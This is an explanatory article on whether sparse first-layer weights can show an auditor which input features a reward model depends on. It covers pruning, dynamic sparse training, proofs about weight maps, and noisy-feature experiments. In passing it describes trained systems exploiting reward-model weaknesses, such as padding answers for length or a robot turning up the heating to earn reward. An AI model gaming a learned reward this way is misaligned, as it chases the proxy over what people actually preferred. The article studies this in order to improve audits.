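# Can sparse weights show what a reward model depends on?

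## Reward models, sparse weights and what an audit needs

A reward model is a neural network that scores behaviour, such as a robot's movements or a chatbot's answer. Developers fit it to people's preferences and then train a second system to produce behaviour that scores higher. They do this because many goals are easier to recognise than to write down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Both are hard to define by a formula over a robot's sensors, but anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one. Developers of language models adopted the method, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it with the success of ChatGPT.

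The second system will learn to produce whatever the score rewards, so it matters which features of the behaviour the score depends on. These are hard to identify in an ordinary fully connected network, because every input feature feeds every unit of the first layer. Some researchers train networks with most of those connections missing, and have treated the remaining ones as a list of the features the network uses. The question is whether an auditor, someone who checks a reward model before others build on it, can trust such a list.

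### Training on pairs

Reward models are trained on comparisons. Christiano and colleagues showed people two video clips, each lasting one to two seconds, and asked which was better. People could also call a tie or decline to compare. The network gives a reward to each moment, and a clip's score is the sum of those rewards. For text, the reward model is usually a language model with one small linear layer on top, which turns the model's final internal state into a single number for the whole answer.

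To get from scores to choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If behaviour A has score $r_A$ and behaviour B has score $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

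Training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that multiply signals on their way from one unit to the next) so as to reduce the cross-entropy loss. Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, use the standard form, which for one pair is

$$L = -\big[\,y \log P(A \succ B) + (1 - y) \log P(B \succ A)\,\big],$$

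where $y$ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B, and 0.5 for a tie.

If the network scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is about 0.82. If the person chose A, the loss is −log 0.82, about 0.20. If the person chose B, the loss is −log 0.18, about 1.70, and the gradient on the scores is about 4.5 times as large, in the opposite direction. Adding 100 to both scores would not change the probability, the losses or the gradients.

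The loss depends only on the score differences between answers in the training pairs, so two networks that produce the same differences have the same loss, even if one scores answers by their content and the other by their word count.

### Right for the wrong reason

A teacher who marks essays by the number of pages would rank most classes roughly right, since students who know more tend to write more. The ranking would go wrong once the students worked out how the teacher marks.

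Something close to this happens in real reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) generated three answers to each of a set of grade-school maths questions: a correct one of about 171 words on average, an incorrect one of about 184, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477. An older reward model, built on the DeBERTa language model, did no better than chance at telling the correct answer from the incorrect one when neither was padded. When the correct answer was padded, the model usually preferred it. That preference was right, but the mathematics can have had little to do with it. Several newer models gave long answers lower scores instead, so an auditor cannot assume the direction of the bias.

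An accuracy test on ordinary pairs would count every padded answer the DeBERTa model got right as a success. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) object to such tests for this reason in *Reward Auditor*. They propose that auditors check whether a reward model has systematic weaknesses under realistic changes to its inputs. But an input can be changed in endless ways, and auditors have to choose which to try. A trustworthy list of the features the score depends on would settle most of that choice in advance, which is much of the appeal of sparse networks here.

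### Sparse weights and how to get them

*Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues, 2019) defines a network's sparsity as the fraction of its weights that are zero. At 90% sparsity, nine in ten possible connections are absent. This is weight sparsity, which differs from activation sparsity, where most units output zero on any one input but other units may become active on the next. A short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, makes the same distinction.

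A network can have sparse weights without sparse activations, or the reverse. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) cut the first layer of a digit-recognition network to 8% of its weights, and on average 38% of that layer's activations were still nonzero. To isolate circuits (small parts of a network that carry out one task), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models with about one weight in 1,000 and one activation in four nonzero. They count mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their blocks on any one input, as weight-dense because almost all the weights are nonzero. The difference matters for an audit because a weight fixed at zero is zero for every text, while a unit that is inactive on one text may be connected to every input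 and may activate on another.

The older way to get a sparse network is to train a dense one and then prune it. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) lists magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, among the simplest and most effective schemes. Han and colleagues first trained the network normally. They then removed every weight whose absolute value fell below a threshold, which they set for each layer as a multiple of the standard deviation of its weights. Finally, they retrained the remaining weights from their existing values, using a mask to keep the removed weights at zero. The mask is a grid of ones and zeros in the same shape as the weight matrix. For example, if four weights are 0.8, −0.02, 0.3 and −0.6 and the threshold is 0.1, the mask is 1, 0, 1, 1.

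Repeating the cycle reduced AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy. Without retraining, accuracy began to fall when about a third of the connections were left, whereas with retraining it held up until only about a tenth were left. This suggests that retraining changed the surviving weights to compensate for the ones that were removed.

Dynamic sparse training skips the dense network. Training starts from a random mask, and at intervals the algorithm drops some connections and grows the same number elsewhere, so that the total stays constant. Take a layer with 50 possible connections, of which 10 are live, and a drop fraction of 0.2. One update goes like this:

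1. Sort the 10 live weights by absolute value and remove the two smallest. Eight connections remain, and 42 positions are empty.
2. Choose two of the empty positions and open a connection at each.
3. Go on training the 10 live weights until the next update.

The main algorithms differ at the second step. *Scalable Training of Artificial Neural Networks with Adaptive Sparse Connectivity* (Mocanu, Mocanu and colleagues, 2017) introduced sparse evolutionary training (SET), which picks the two positions at random. SET updates the mask after every pass through the data, with a drop fraction of 0.3 in the paper's experiments. The last update only removes connections, but the finished mask can still contain connections that were added at random one pass earlier and were just large enough to survive the final cut.

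RigL, the algorithm of Evci and colleagues, adds connections at the empty positions where the gradient of the loss is largest. An absent weight still has a gradient, which measures how fast the loss would change if the weight moved away from zero. The new connections start at zero, so adding them doesn't change the network's output, and the next training steps give them a value. RigL updated the mask every 100 steps, changed fewer connections each time, and stopped updating it about three-quarters of the way through training.

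The usual control for both algorithms is static sparse training, in which a random mask never changes. On ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, Evci and colleagues trained a 90% sparse network to 65.8% accuracy with a static mask, 69.6% with SET and 72.0% with RigL, against 76.8% for the dense network. The placement of connections affects accuracy, but a random mask still achieves most of the dense network's accuracy, which is a reason to be careful about interpreting any single connection.

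These methods were built to save memory and computation, so they are an awkward fit for an audit. In the runs where every other layer had the same sparsity, Evci and colleagues left the first layer dense, because making it sparse hurt performance disproportionately and hardly shrank the network. But an auditor would want that layer in particular to be sparse.

### Reading the survivors

A connection map gives, for each input feature, the number of its surviving connections or their total absolute weight. Atashgahi, Sokar and colleagues (2022), in *Quick and Robust Feature Selection*, use the total and call it neuron strength; "input strength" is a plainer name. For input feature $i$ it is

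$$s_i = \sum_j |W_{ij}|,$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight from that feature to unit $j$ of the first hidden layer. Atashgahi and colleagues rank all features by $s_i$ after training and keep the top ones.

Counting a feature's surviving weights can give a different ranking from adding up their strengths. Muslimani and colleagues describe a household robot that learns from people's preferences how to tidy a toy room, while its sensors also pick up the children's voices and the room temperature. Suppose "toys on the floor" has two surviving weights, 0.9 and −0.7, and "room temperature" has two, 0.1 and 0.05. The features tie by count, but the absolute values of their weights add up to 1.6 for the toys and 0.15 for the temperature.

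The idea that such maps show which inputs matter came from work on images of handwritten digits. Han and colleagues noticed that the first-layer weights that survived pruning clustered on the middle of the image, where the digits are. Mocanu and colleagues saw the same pattern under SET, where pixels in the centre gained connections and those at the edge ended with few or none. They suggested using this pattern to detect the most important features. *A Brain-inspired Algorithm for Training Highly Sparse Neural Networks* (2019) went further and reported that the inputs' evolved connections reflect "very well" their impact on the task. Muslimani and colleagues applied the practice to reward models, reporting connection counts for R2N, a sparse reward model for simulated robots.

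Digits are an easy case, though. The edge pixels are blank in nearly every image, so they carry almost no information and provide almost no training signal. Any sensible method would ignore them. The features that worry an auditor, such as the length of an answer, vary often and do carry information.

Some researchers in this area use more than the weights. In *Where to Pay Attention in Sparse Training for Feature Selection?*, Sokar, Pechenizkiy and colleagues (2022) add a term for how sensitive the loss is to each feature's reconstruction, and sum the result over all of training.

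### What "depends on" can mean

Whether the list is right depends on what it is supposed to be a list of. The weakest sense is functional dependence. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, call an input $x$ of a function $f(x, y)$ influential if there are values $x_1$, $x_2$ and $y$ for which

$$f(x_1, y) \neq f(x_2, y).$$

One such case is enough, however strange. If the tidying robot's reward model lowers its score whenever the thermometer reads above 60 °C, the score functionally depends on temperature, even if no toy room ever gets that hot.

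Dependence in use is stricter, because changing the feature has to alter the score on inputs that the model meets in practice. It is also a matter of degree. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) points out that some learning algorithms will use any feature with even a small association to the target, so every available feature may show some low-level use, and an auditor may have to rank features by the size of their effect. With reward models, the inputs met in practice also change, because the system being trained to raise the score will move towards unusual inputs if they score well. A dependence that has no effect on scores in the preference data can therefore come into use later. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting fresh comparisons during training partly to stop the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

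A model can also rely on an underlying quantity through a proxy, a feature correlated with that quantity. Datta and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that decides on home loans in four zip codes, two mostly white and two mostly black. If the bank lends only in the two white zip codes, it relies on race, although race is not among the inputs. If it lends in one white and one black zip code, perhaps because both are suburbs, it uses zip code but does not rely on race. In both cases, a list of the inputs used would contain only zip code.

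*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) distinguishes a feature's capacity to act as a proxy from a model's use of it. In models simple enough to interpret directly, such as linear ones, the size of a feature's coefficient shows how much the model uses it. In more complex models, one has to intervene on the feature and see how the prediction changes. Much of the hope for connection maps is that sparsity will bring neural networks closer to the models that can be interpreted directly.

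Length is the standard example of a proxy in reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer responses are over-represented among those that annotators chose, which can lead a reward model to learn length as a stand-in for quality. Some of this reliance on length is legitimate. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer response, two methods for removing the length bias more than doubled the failure rate. An auditor could not determine from a connection map whether a given proxy is acceptable, and Datta and colleagues also leave that judgement to people in their framework.

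### Two ways to be wrong

An auditor who relies on a connection map can raise a false alarm when a feature has surviving connections but doesn't affect the score. This can happen in dynamic sparse training because the developer fixes the number of connections beforehand, and any that the useful features don't need may end up on features the score doesn't use. The auditor can also miss a feature that the reward model relies on but the map doesn't show, as the bank's model relies on race.

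A miss does more harm than a false alarm. A false alarm wastes an afternoon of testing or, at worst, leads someone to remove a harmless input. After a miss, the flawed reward model passes its audit and is used to train another system. An auditor can trade one error for the other by moving the cut-off. Counting only features with high input strength produces fewer false alarms but more misses.

An auditor needs to know two things about the connection map. The first is whether a feature's absence from the map shows that the score does not depend on it functionally, in use or through a proxy. The second is whether the score depends in use on a feature that appears with a high input strength, and by about as much as the feature's rank suggests.

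## What a missing or surviving connection proves mathematically

If every first-layer weight from a feature is exactly zero, and the feature enters the network nowhere else, then changing that feature alone cannot change the score. A surviving connection, however large its weight, does not prove that changing the feature can change the score.

### The exact-zero guarantee

The proof takes a few lines. Unit $j$ of the first hidden layer receives the inputs only through the sum

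$$z_j = b_j + \sum_i W_{ij}\,x_i,$$

where $b_j$ is a constant. If $W_{kj} = 0$ for every unit $j$, then feature $x_k$ is multiplied by zero in every sum, and no $z_j$ changes when $x_k$ does. The later layers compute the score from the $z_j$ and nothing else, so the score doesn't change either. This holds for every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. An empty column therefore rules out functional dependence, and with it dependence in use.

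Tank, Shojaie and colleagues (2018) used the guarantee in *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series* to find which time series help predict others. *Gradient-Based Neural DAG Learning* (2019) gives a more general version: the output cannot depend on an input if every path between them contains a zero weight. So a feature can keep several first-layer connections and still have no effect on the output. To check for this, an auditor can replace each weight with its absolute value and multiply the layers' matrices. A zero in the product means that no path of nonzero weights connects that input to that output.

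The guarantee holds only if the feature enters the network nowhere else, which also needs checking. The recurrent network that Tank and colleagues used has four input matrices, and the feature's column has to be empty in all four. Some networks also have skip connections, which can carry the feature past the first layer. Preprocessing can break the guarantee too. If the developer divides every input by the sum of all the inputs, changing one feature changes the values of all the others before they reach the network.

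Many reward models are ensembles, which average the scores of several networks. The average is guaranteed not to depend on a feature only if none of the networks depends on it. If each of three networks independently drops a feature with probability one half, the probability that all three drop it is only one in eight.

Empty columns are also rare unless the training method aims for them. In a layer of 256 units with a random mask at 90% sparsity, the chance that a given feature has no connections is $0.9^{256}$, about two in a trillion. Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks*, point out that penalising weights one by one is poorly suited to dropping features, because a feature disappears only when all its weights reach zero together. The usual remedy is the group lasso, a penalty on the combined size of all the weights leaving a feature. Tank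 and colleagues paired it with a training algorithm that produces exact zeros, because ordinary gradient descent tends to leave small weights instead. An auditor who rounds a weight of 0.001 to zero loses the guarantee, because the next layer may multiply the signal by 1,000.

### Small weights with large effects

Consider a reward model with two features and two hidden units:

$$r = 10\,f(0.1\,x_1) + 0.1\,f(2\,x_2).$$

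Here $f$ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For positive inputs the formula simplifies to $r = x_1 + 0.2\,x_2$. The input weight of $x_2$ is 20 times that of $x_1$, but $x_2$ has one fifth as much effect on the score.

Magnitude pruning of the first layer would remove the weight of 0.1 and leave $r = 0.2\,x_2$. Before pruning, behaviour A with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$ scores 3.2, and behaviour B with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 5$ scores 2.0. After pruning, A scores 0.2 and B scores 1.0, so the preference reverses. Retraining might recover some of the accuracy if $x_2$ is correlated with $x_1$ in the data, but the model would then be using $x_2$ as a proxy for $x_1$. Pruning half of each layer would remove the first weight on $x_1$'s path and the second weight on $x_2$'s path, so the score would always be zero.

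The example works because of a general property of the ReLU. For any positive number $\lambda$, $f(\lambda z) = \lambda f(z)$, and so

$$c\,f(a\,x) = \frac{c}{\lambda}\,f(\lambda a\,x).$$

Multiplying everything entering a unit by $\lambda$ and dividing everything leaving it by $\lambda$ does not change the function. With $\lambda = 100$ for the first unit, the example becomes $0.1\,f(10\,x_1) + 0.1\,f(2\,x_2)$. Every score stays the same, but $x_1$ now has five times the input weight of $x_2$, so input strength cannot be a property of the network's behaviour. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) shows that rescaling can also arbitrarily change rankings of hidden units by the variance of their activations.

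Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, tested how rescaling affects pruning in a real network. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, and rescaled its channels by factors drawn at random from 1, 128 and 4,096, which left its outputs unchanged. Then they pruned the 80% of weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained. The network reached 15.8% accuracy, compared with 66.5% without rescaling. They also pruned by path magnitude, which multiplies the absolute weights along each path through a connection and adds up the products. This gave 66.0% accuracy with or without rescaling. In the two-feature example, the path products are 1 for $x_1$ and 0.2 for $x_2$, which match the features' effects.

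The rescaling by 4,096 was deliberate, and without it magnitude pruning did slightly better than the path method. So the sizes of weights after ordinary training do carry some information. Part of the reason may be weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights. For a unit with one input and one output, the penalty for a given effect is smallest when the two weights are equal in size. In the example, that would give $x_1$ an input weight of 1 and $x_2$ an input weight of about 0.45. These weights rank the features correctly, although their ratio is 2.2 and the ratio of the effects is 5. When several features share a unit, even the ranking can fail. The penalty then balances the outgoing weight against all the incoming weights together, so a feature with a small incoming weight gets a large outgoing weight if it shares the unit with a feature whose incoming weight is large.

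### Weights that cancel

Path products don't solve everything, because the contributions of two hidden units can cancel. Take

$$r = f(x_2 + 5\,x_1) - f(5\,x_1).$$

When both inputs are positive, $r = x_2$, and $x_1$ has no effect. Yet the input strength is 10 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. The path products are also 10 and 1, because they ignore signs.

The cancellation in this example fails when $x_2$ is negative. At $x_2 = -3$, the score is −3 if $x_1 = 1$ and −1 if $x_1 = 0.2$. The score functionally depends on $x_1$, but changing $x_1$ has no effect in use as long as $x_2$ stays positive. If a system trained on this reward found a way to make $x_2$ negative, $x_1$ would start to affect the reward.

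Tank and colleagues acknowledge that an empty column is sufficient for independence but not necessary, because cancellations can also produce it. They rely on their penalty to steer training towards empty columns instead of cancellations. *Learning Sparse Nonparametric DAGs* (2019) proves that a network with an empty column for every irrelevant feature always exists. If the output doesn't depend on a feature, setting that feature to zero for every input changes nothing, and this is the same as emptying its column. An auditor can therefore test a feature by emptying its column and comparing the scores. If any score changes, the model depended on the feature, but if none change, the auditor has learned only about the inputs tried.

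### Units of measurement

Input weights also depend on the units in which the developer records a feature. Suppose a linear reward adds 0.004 for each word in an answer and 0.5 if the answer opens with a greeting. Between an answer of 100 words and one of 500, length changes the score by 1.6, over three times the effect of the greeting. But length has less than a hundredth of the greeting's weight, so pruning would remove it first. Recording length in thousands of words would change its weight from 0.004 to 4, making it larger than the greeting's.

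A feature's units can affect dynamic sparse training in two opposite ways. The gradient on a connection is proportional to the feature's value, so a raw word count in the hundreds tends to produce large gradients. RigL grows connections where gradients are largest, so it would be likely to add this one. But the useful weight on a word count is tiny, so the next pruning step, which drops the smallest weights, may remove the connection.

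The usual fix is to divide each feature by its standard deviation. Each weight then measures the effect of a typical variation in that feature across the training data. If the standard deviation of length is 100 words, the weight on length becomes 0.4, slightly less than the greeting's raw 0.5. This weight is useful only while lengths stay close to those in the training data. A system that learns to write 2,000 extra words, or 20 standard deviations, gains 8 points.

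### Duplicated features and proxies

Even if we can interpret a given network's weights, other networks may fit the data equally well. Suppose the true reward equals $x_1$, and $x_1 = x_2$ in every training example. Then any linear reward whose two weights add up to 1 fits the data perfectly.

| Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on $x_2$ | Score at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$ | Score at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
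| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 3 |

More data of the same kind wouldn't settle which row is chosen. A penalty on squared weights would select the even split. A limit on the number of connections would select one of the first two rows, and which one could depend on the random starting mask. If $x_1$ is the correctness of an answer and $x_2$ its confident tone, the second row is a serious flaw that no test on the training data can detect. The map still shows that this row was chosen, because the column for $x_1$ is empty. *A Tensor Neural Network for Interpretable and Predictive Representations* (2026) makes a related point about the number of features a network has to learn. If fewer would represent the target equally well, no method can consistently tell the larger number from the smaller.

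A model with an empty column for one feature can also reconstruct that feature from others. For example, a developer who wants to stop a reward model from using answer length might remove the word count but leave in the lengths of the introduction, body and conclusion. Equal weights on those three recover the word count exactly. The empty column still guarantees that changing the word-count input alone has no effect, but a longer answer must have at least one longer part, so the reward can still depend on length.

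Many imperfect proxies can together track a forbidden feature almost perfectly. Suppose each proxy equals the forbidden feature plus independent noise with the same variance as the feature. A single proxy then has a correlation of 0.71 with the feature, the average of four has 0.89, and the average of 16 has 0.97. Each proxy in the average of 16 has a weight of only one sixteenth, so a model could rely heavily on a forbidden feature while every input involved looked minor. Sparsity offers some protection, because a model that can keep only one of the 16 proxies can't exceed a correlation of 0.71.

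### When a penalty selects the wrong feature

Exact duplicates are an extreme case. Statisticians know in some detail what happens with ordinary correlations for the lasso, which fits a linear model while penalising the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty drives some weights to exactly zero, and the lasso is the standard tool for choosing features in linear models. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, asked when it finds the right ones, given plenty of data. Their answer is the irrepresentable condition,

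$$\left|\,C_{21}\,C_{11}^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_1)\,\right| < 1,$$

which has to hold for each irrelevant feature. $C_{11}$ holds the correlations among the relevant features, $C_{21}$ those between the irrelevant and the relevant ones, and $\mathrm{sign}(\beta_1)$ the signs of the true weights. In words: predict the irrelevant feature from the relevant ones by linear regression, multiply each coefficient by +1 or −1 according to the sign of that relevant feature's true weight, and add up the results. The total must lie between −1 and 1. Apart from a technicality about totals that approach 1, the condition is both necessary and sufficient.

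With one relevant and one irrelevant feature, the total is just their correlation, so the lasso succeeds unless the two are nearly identical. Three features are enough for it to fail. In Zhao and Yu's example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and the outcome is $2x_1 + 3x_2$ plus noise. The irrelevant feature is a blend of the other two:

$$x_3 = \tfrac{2}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}e,$$

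where $e$ is independent noise. The total is 2/3 + 2/3, which exceeds 1. The lasso picks up $x_3$ first and never drops it, because one weight on $x_3$ does part of the work of two weights and costs less. With unlimited data, and a penalty of 0.5 per unit of weight added to half the mean squared error, the solution has weights of 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5. The irrelevant feature ties for the largest weight and has three times the weight of $x_1$. If the true weight of $x_1$ is −2 instead of 2, the two terms cancel, the total is zero, and the lasso succeeds.

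Zhao and Yu also drew correlation matrices at random to see how often the condition holds. With 8 features, one of them relevant, it always held. With 32 features, 8 of them relevant, it held in 22% of cases, and with 64 features, 16 of them relevant, in 4%.

Pruning and dynamic sparse training don't use the lasso's penalty, but a tight limit on connections can lead to the same mistake. In the three-feature example, a linear model limited to one feature does best with $x_3$, which accounts for 85% of the predictable variation, compared with 69% for $x_2$. With a limit of two, it would choose the right pair. But Zhao and Yu note that when there are few features and a lot of data, fitting an ordinary linear regression and removing the small weights selects the right features even where the lasso fails. That result depends on each feature having a single weight that the data determine, which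 isn't the case in a neural network.

### What is known for neural networks

Even unlimited data can't determine a network's first-layer weights, but it can determine which features have nonzero columns in the weight matrix. *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the two. If the later layers are unrestricted, they can undo any invertible mixing of the hidden units, so many first-layer matrices give the same function. The mixing can change the weights within a column, but not whether the column is all zeros. This is one reason to trust the presence or absence of a feature more than its rank among the features.

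Dinh and Ho proved that a two-stage training method finds the right set of features, given enough data. The first stage fits the network with a group lasso. The second fits it again with a separate penalty for each feature, and features that were weaker in the first stage get heavier penalties. Its only requirement for the inputs is that none are perfectly correlated, so the proof doesn't need the irrepresentable condition. The proof also assumes that the activation functions are smooth, which excludes the ReLU, and that training finds the best possible weights.

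Dinh and Ho then tried the two-stage method on simulated data with 5,000 examples and 50 features, 10 of which mattered. It selected exactly the right features in 63 of 100 runs, while the plain group lasso never did. In all but one run, the plain group lasso kept every relevant feature and failed to remove irrelevant ones. The two-stage method was good at removing irrelevant features but sometimes removed relevant ones. Despite its worse overall record, the plain group lasso could be safer for an audit, where missing a relevant feature does more harm than keeping an irrelevant one.

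*A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci, 2025) gives the first proof that an algorithm recovers the sparse weights themselves in ReLU networks. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and a single output, on data that a sparse network generated from independent, normally distributed inputs. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci suggest that developers could approximate independence by whitening the data, which removes correlations. But whitening replaces each input with a mixture of the original features, so a zero weight would no longer refer to a feature the auditor can name. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci also state that no existing approach to sparse training, including iterative pruning and dynamic sparse training, has a recovery guarantee. Du and colleagues avoid gradient descent because it can settle on solutions whose properties are hard to guarantee.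 Their method analyses the data directly and has a proof, but it doesn't certify a network that someone else has already trained.

All of these theorems concern the prediction of a measured outcome. Reward models learn from comparisons, which leave more undetermined.

### Features the comparisons leave undetermined

Take a linear reward, $r = \sum_k w_k x_k$, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. For a pair of behaviours A and B, the gradient on the weight of feature $k$ is

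$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \big(P(A \succ B) - y\big)\,\big(x_{A,k} - x_{B,k}\big).$$

If the feature has the same value in A and B, the second factor is zero. If that is true of every pair, the weight never receives a gradient and keeps its random starting value, even if the feature varies a great deal from one pair to the next.

Suppose a developer films the tidying robot in pairs of clips, each pair on the same afternoon, so the room temperature is the same in both clips. The weight on temperature starts at 0.3 per degree and stays there. It doesn't affect any comparison in the data, so the model's accuracy doesn't reveal it. If the robot later learns to turn up the heating by five degrees, it earns an extra reward of 1.5 at every moment. A connection map would show temperature with a weight of 0.3, perhaps above features the model learned from the data. The auditor would be right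 to worry, although the weight doesn't reflect anything people preferred.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives the general theory for linear rewards. It shows that the error in the learned weights shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but it measures that error only along directions in which the compared behaviours differ. In one of its examples, the two behaviours have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), so comparing them gives no information about the first weight. When people compare whole clips, only each feature's total over the clip matters. A clip at 18 and then 22 degrees has the same total as one at a steady 20, so comparing those two would not determine the temperature weight either.

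Networks with hidden layers are less clear-cut. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, a feature that is equal in A and B still gets a gradient through any unit that is active for one behaviour and inactive for the other. If a unit is active for both, the two contributions cancel. Weight decay would slowly shrink a weight that gets no other gradient. In a linear model, starting the weights at zero would avoid the problem. Whether dynamic sparse training helps depends on the algorithm. RigL grows the connections with the largest gradients, so it would not normally restore a dropped connection that has no gradient, whereas SET can restore it at random with a new starting value.

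Poor coverage of some features can make the system trained on the reward perform worse, and collecting more comparisons may not fix this. Zhu and colleagues construct a linear problem with four possible actions in which a system that maximises the fitted reward falls short of the best achievable reward by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. Lowering the estimated reward of behaviour that the comparisons cover poorly closes the gap as data accumulate. Experiments on misidentified rewards have found related failures in trained networks.

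Reward models for text start from a pretrained language model, so pretraining may determine whatever the preference comparisons leave open. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports systematic differences in values between reward models built on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models from both families, using the same amount of preference data from the same source.

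## Sparse reward models tested with planted noise features

The mathematics limits what a connection map can prove, but it doesn't establish how accurate the maps of ordinary trained networks are. The most direct tests of that accuracy use simulated robots. Researchers add inputs of pure noise to the robot's sensor inputs, train sparse networks on both, and count the connections that the noise inputs keep. Because the researchers added the noise themselves, they know which inputs are irrelevant, which an auditor rarely knows in advance.

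### The extremely noisy environment

Grooten, Sokar and colleagues (2023) designed the test, which they call the extremely noisy environment, in *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They start from a standard simulation in which the robot receives its state as a list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. They add noise features to the list, each redrawn at every moment from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, has 17 real features. The list grows to 170 features when 90% of them are noise, and to 1,700 when 99% are.

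Automatic Noise Filtering (ANF) makes the first layer 80% sparse in both the actor, which chooses the robot's actions, and the critics, which estimate how much reward will follow. It updates each layer's mask with SET, which adds connections at random. ANF has no reward model; the robot learns from the true reward. With 90% noise on Humanoid, a simulated human body, ANF achieved a return (the total reward in an episode) of 4,968, compared with 817 for the same learning algorithm with dense networks. On HalfCheetah the gap was smaller, 11,086 against 9,453.

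Muslimani and colleagues applied the test to reward models with R2N ("robust to noise"). They used five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks with a maximum return of 1,000. Noise made up 90% of the state features in three tasks and 70% in the other two. A simulated teacher compared pairs of 50-step clips and preferred the one with the higher true reward. The reward model learned from between 400 and 10,000 of these comparisons, depending on the task.

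The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, with 128 units in each hidden layer. R2N makes only the first layer of each network sparse, starting with a random mask at 80% sparsity. Every 100 training steps, it uses RigL to replace the 20% of connections that have the smallest weights. R2N also makes the first layers of the actor and critics sparse, as ANF does. The main baseline is PEBBLE, which learns from preferences with dense networks.

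Muslimani and colleagues ran R2N and PEBBLE 14 times on each of five tasks, and R2N had the higher average return on all of them. It also improved two other preference-learning methods on every task. In a smaller set of experiments, with five runs per method, they compared R2N with other ways of making the same layers sparse. The table gives the final returns from those experiments and the 14-run averages for dense PEBBLE.

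| Task | Noise | R2N | Fixed random mask | SET | Dense PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 90% | 730 | 738 | 729 | 660 |
| Walker-walk | 90% | 435 | 368 | 329 | 341 |
| Cheetah-run | 90% | 385 | 377 | 404 | 238 |
| Quadruped-walk | 70% | 356 | 284 | 246 | 185 |
| Humanoid-stand | 70% | 155 | 81 | 44 | 6 |

Sparse first layers clearly help when most inputs are noise. On Humanoid-stand, where the result looks most dramatic, even R2N's return was only 155 out of 1,000, so its humanoid hardly learned to stand.

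### Do the connections have to move?

The results for a fixed random mask make it doubtful that R2N does better than dense PEBBLE because it finds the relevant inputs. The fixed mask's connections are placed at random and never move, so training can't shift them toward relevant inputs. Yet on Cheetah-run the fixed mask scored 377, compared with 385 for R2N and 238 for dense PEBBLE. It achieved about 95% of R2N's gain over dense PEBBLE, and the remaining 8-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36).

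With five runs each, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage of 40 points. R2N also learned faster than the fixed mask on Cheetah-run, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.018). But in the first version of their paper, Muslimani and colleagues described the benefit of a moving mask on Cheetah-run and Walker-walk as marginal.

On Humanoid-stand, by contrast, R2N returned 155 and the fixed random mask 81 (p = 0.024), so the fixed mask accounts for only about half of the gain over dense networks. Grooten and colleagues found something similar on their own Humanoid task when they stopped ANF's connections from moving. The moving mask did significantly better than the fixed one, which still beat the dense network. They suggest that having fewer connections to noisy inputs is enough by itself to reduce the distraction.

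A random mask could reduce overfitting to noise features by removing most of the weights on them. On Cheetah-run, a dense first layer has 19,712 such weights, which can memorise chance patterns in 1,000 comparisons. A random mask at 80% sparsity leaves about 3,940. It also removes four-fifths of the weights on real features, but the reward model may not need many of those.

The results for SET make it less clear whether moving connections helps. SET, which also moves connections, had the highest return of all on Cheetah-run but did worse than the fixed mask on Humanoid-stand. If moving connections were helpful in itself, SET should have beaten the fixed mask there. Perhaps replacing connections at random disturbs training on a hard task more than it helps.

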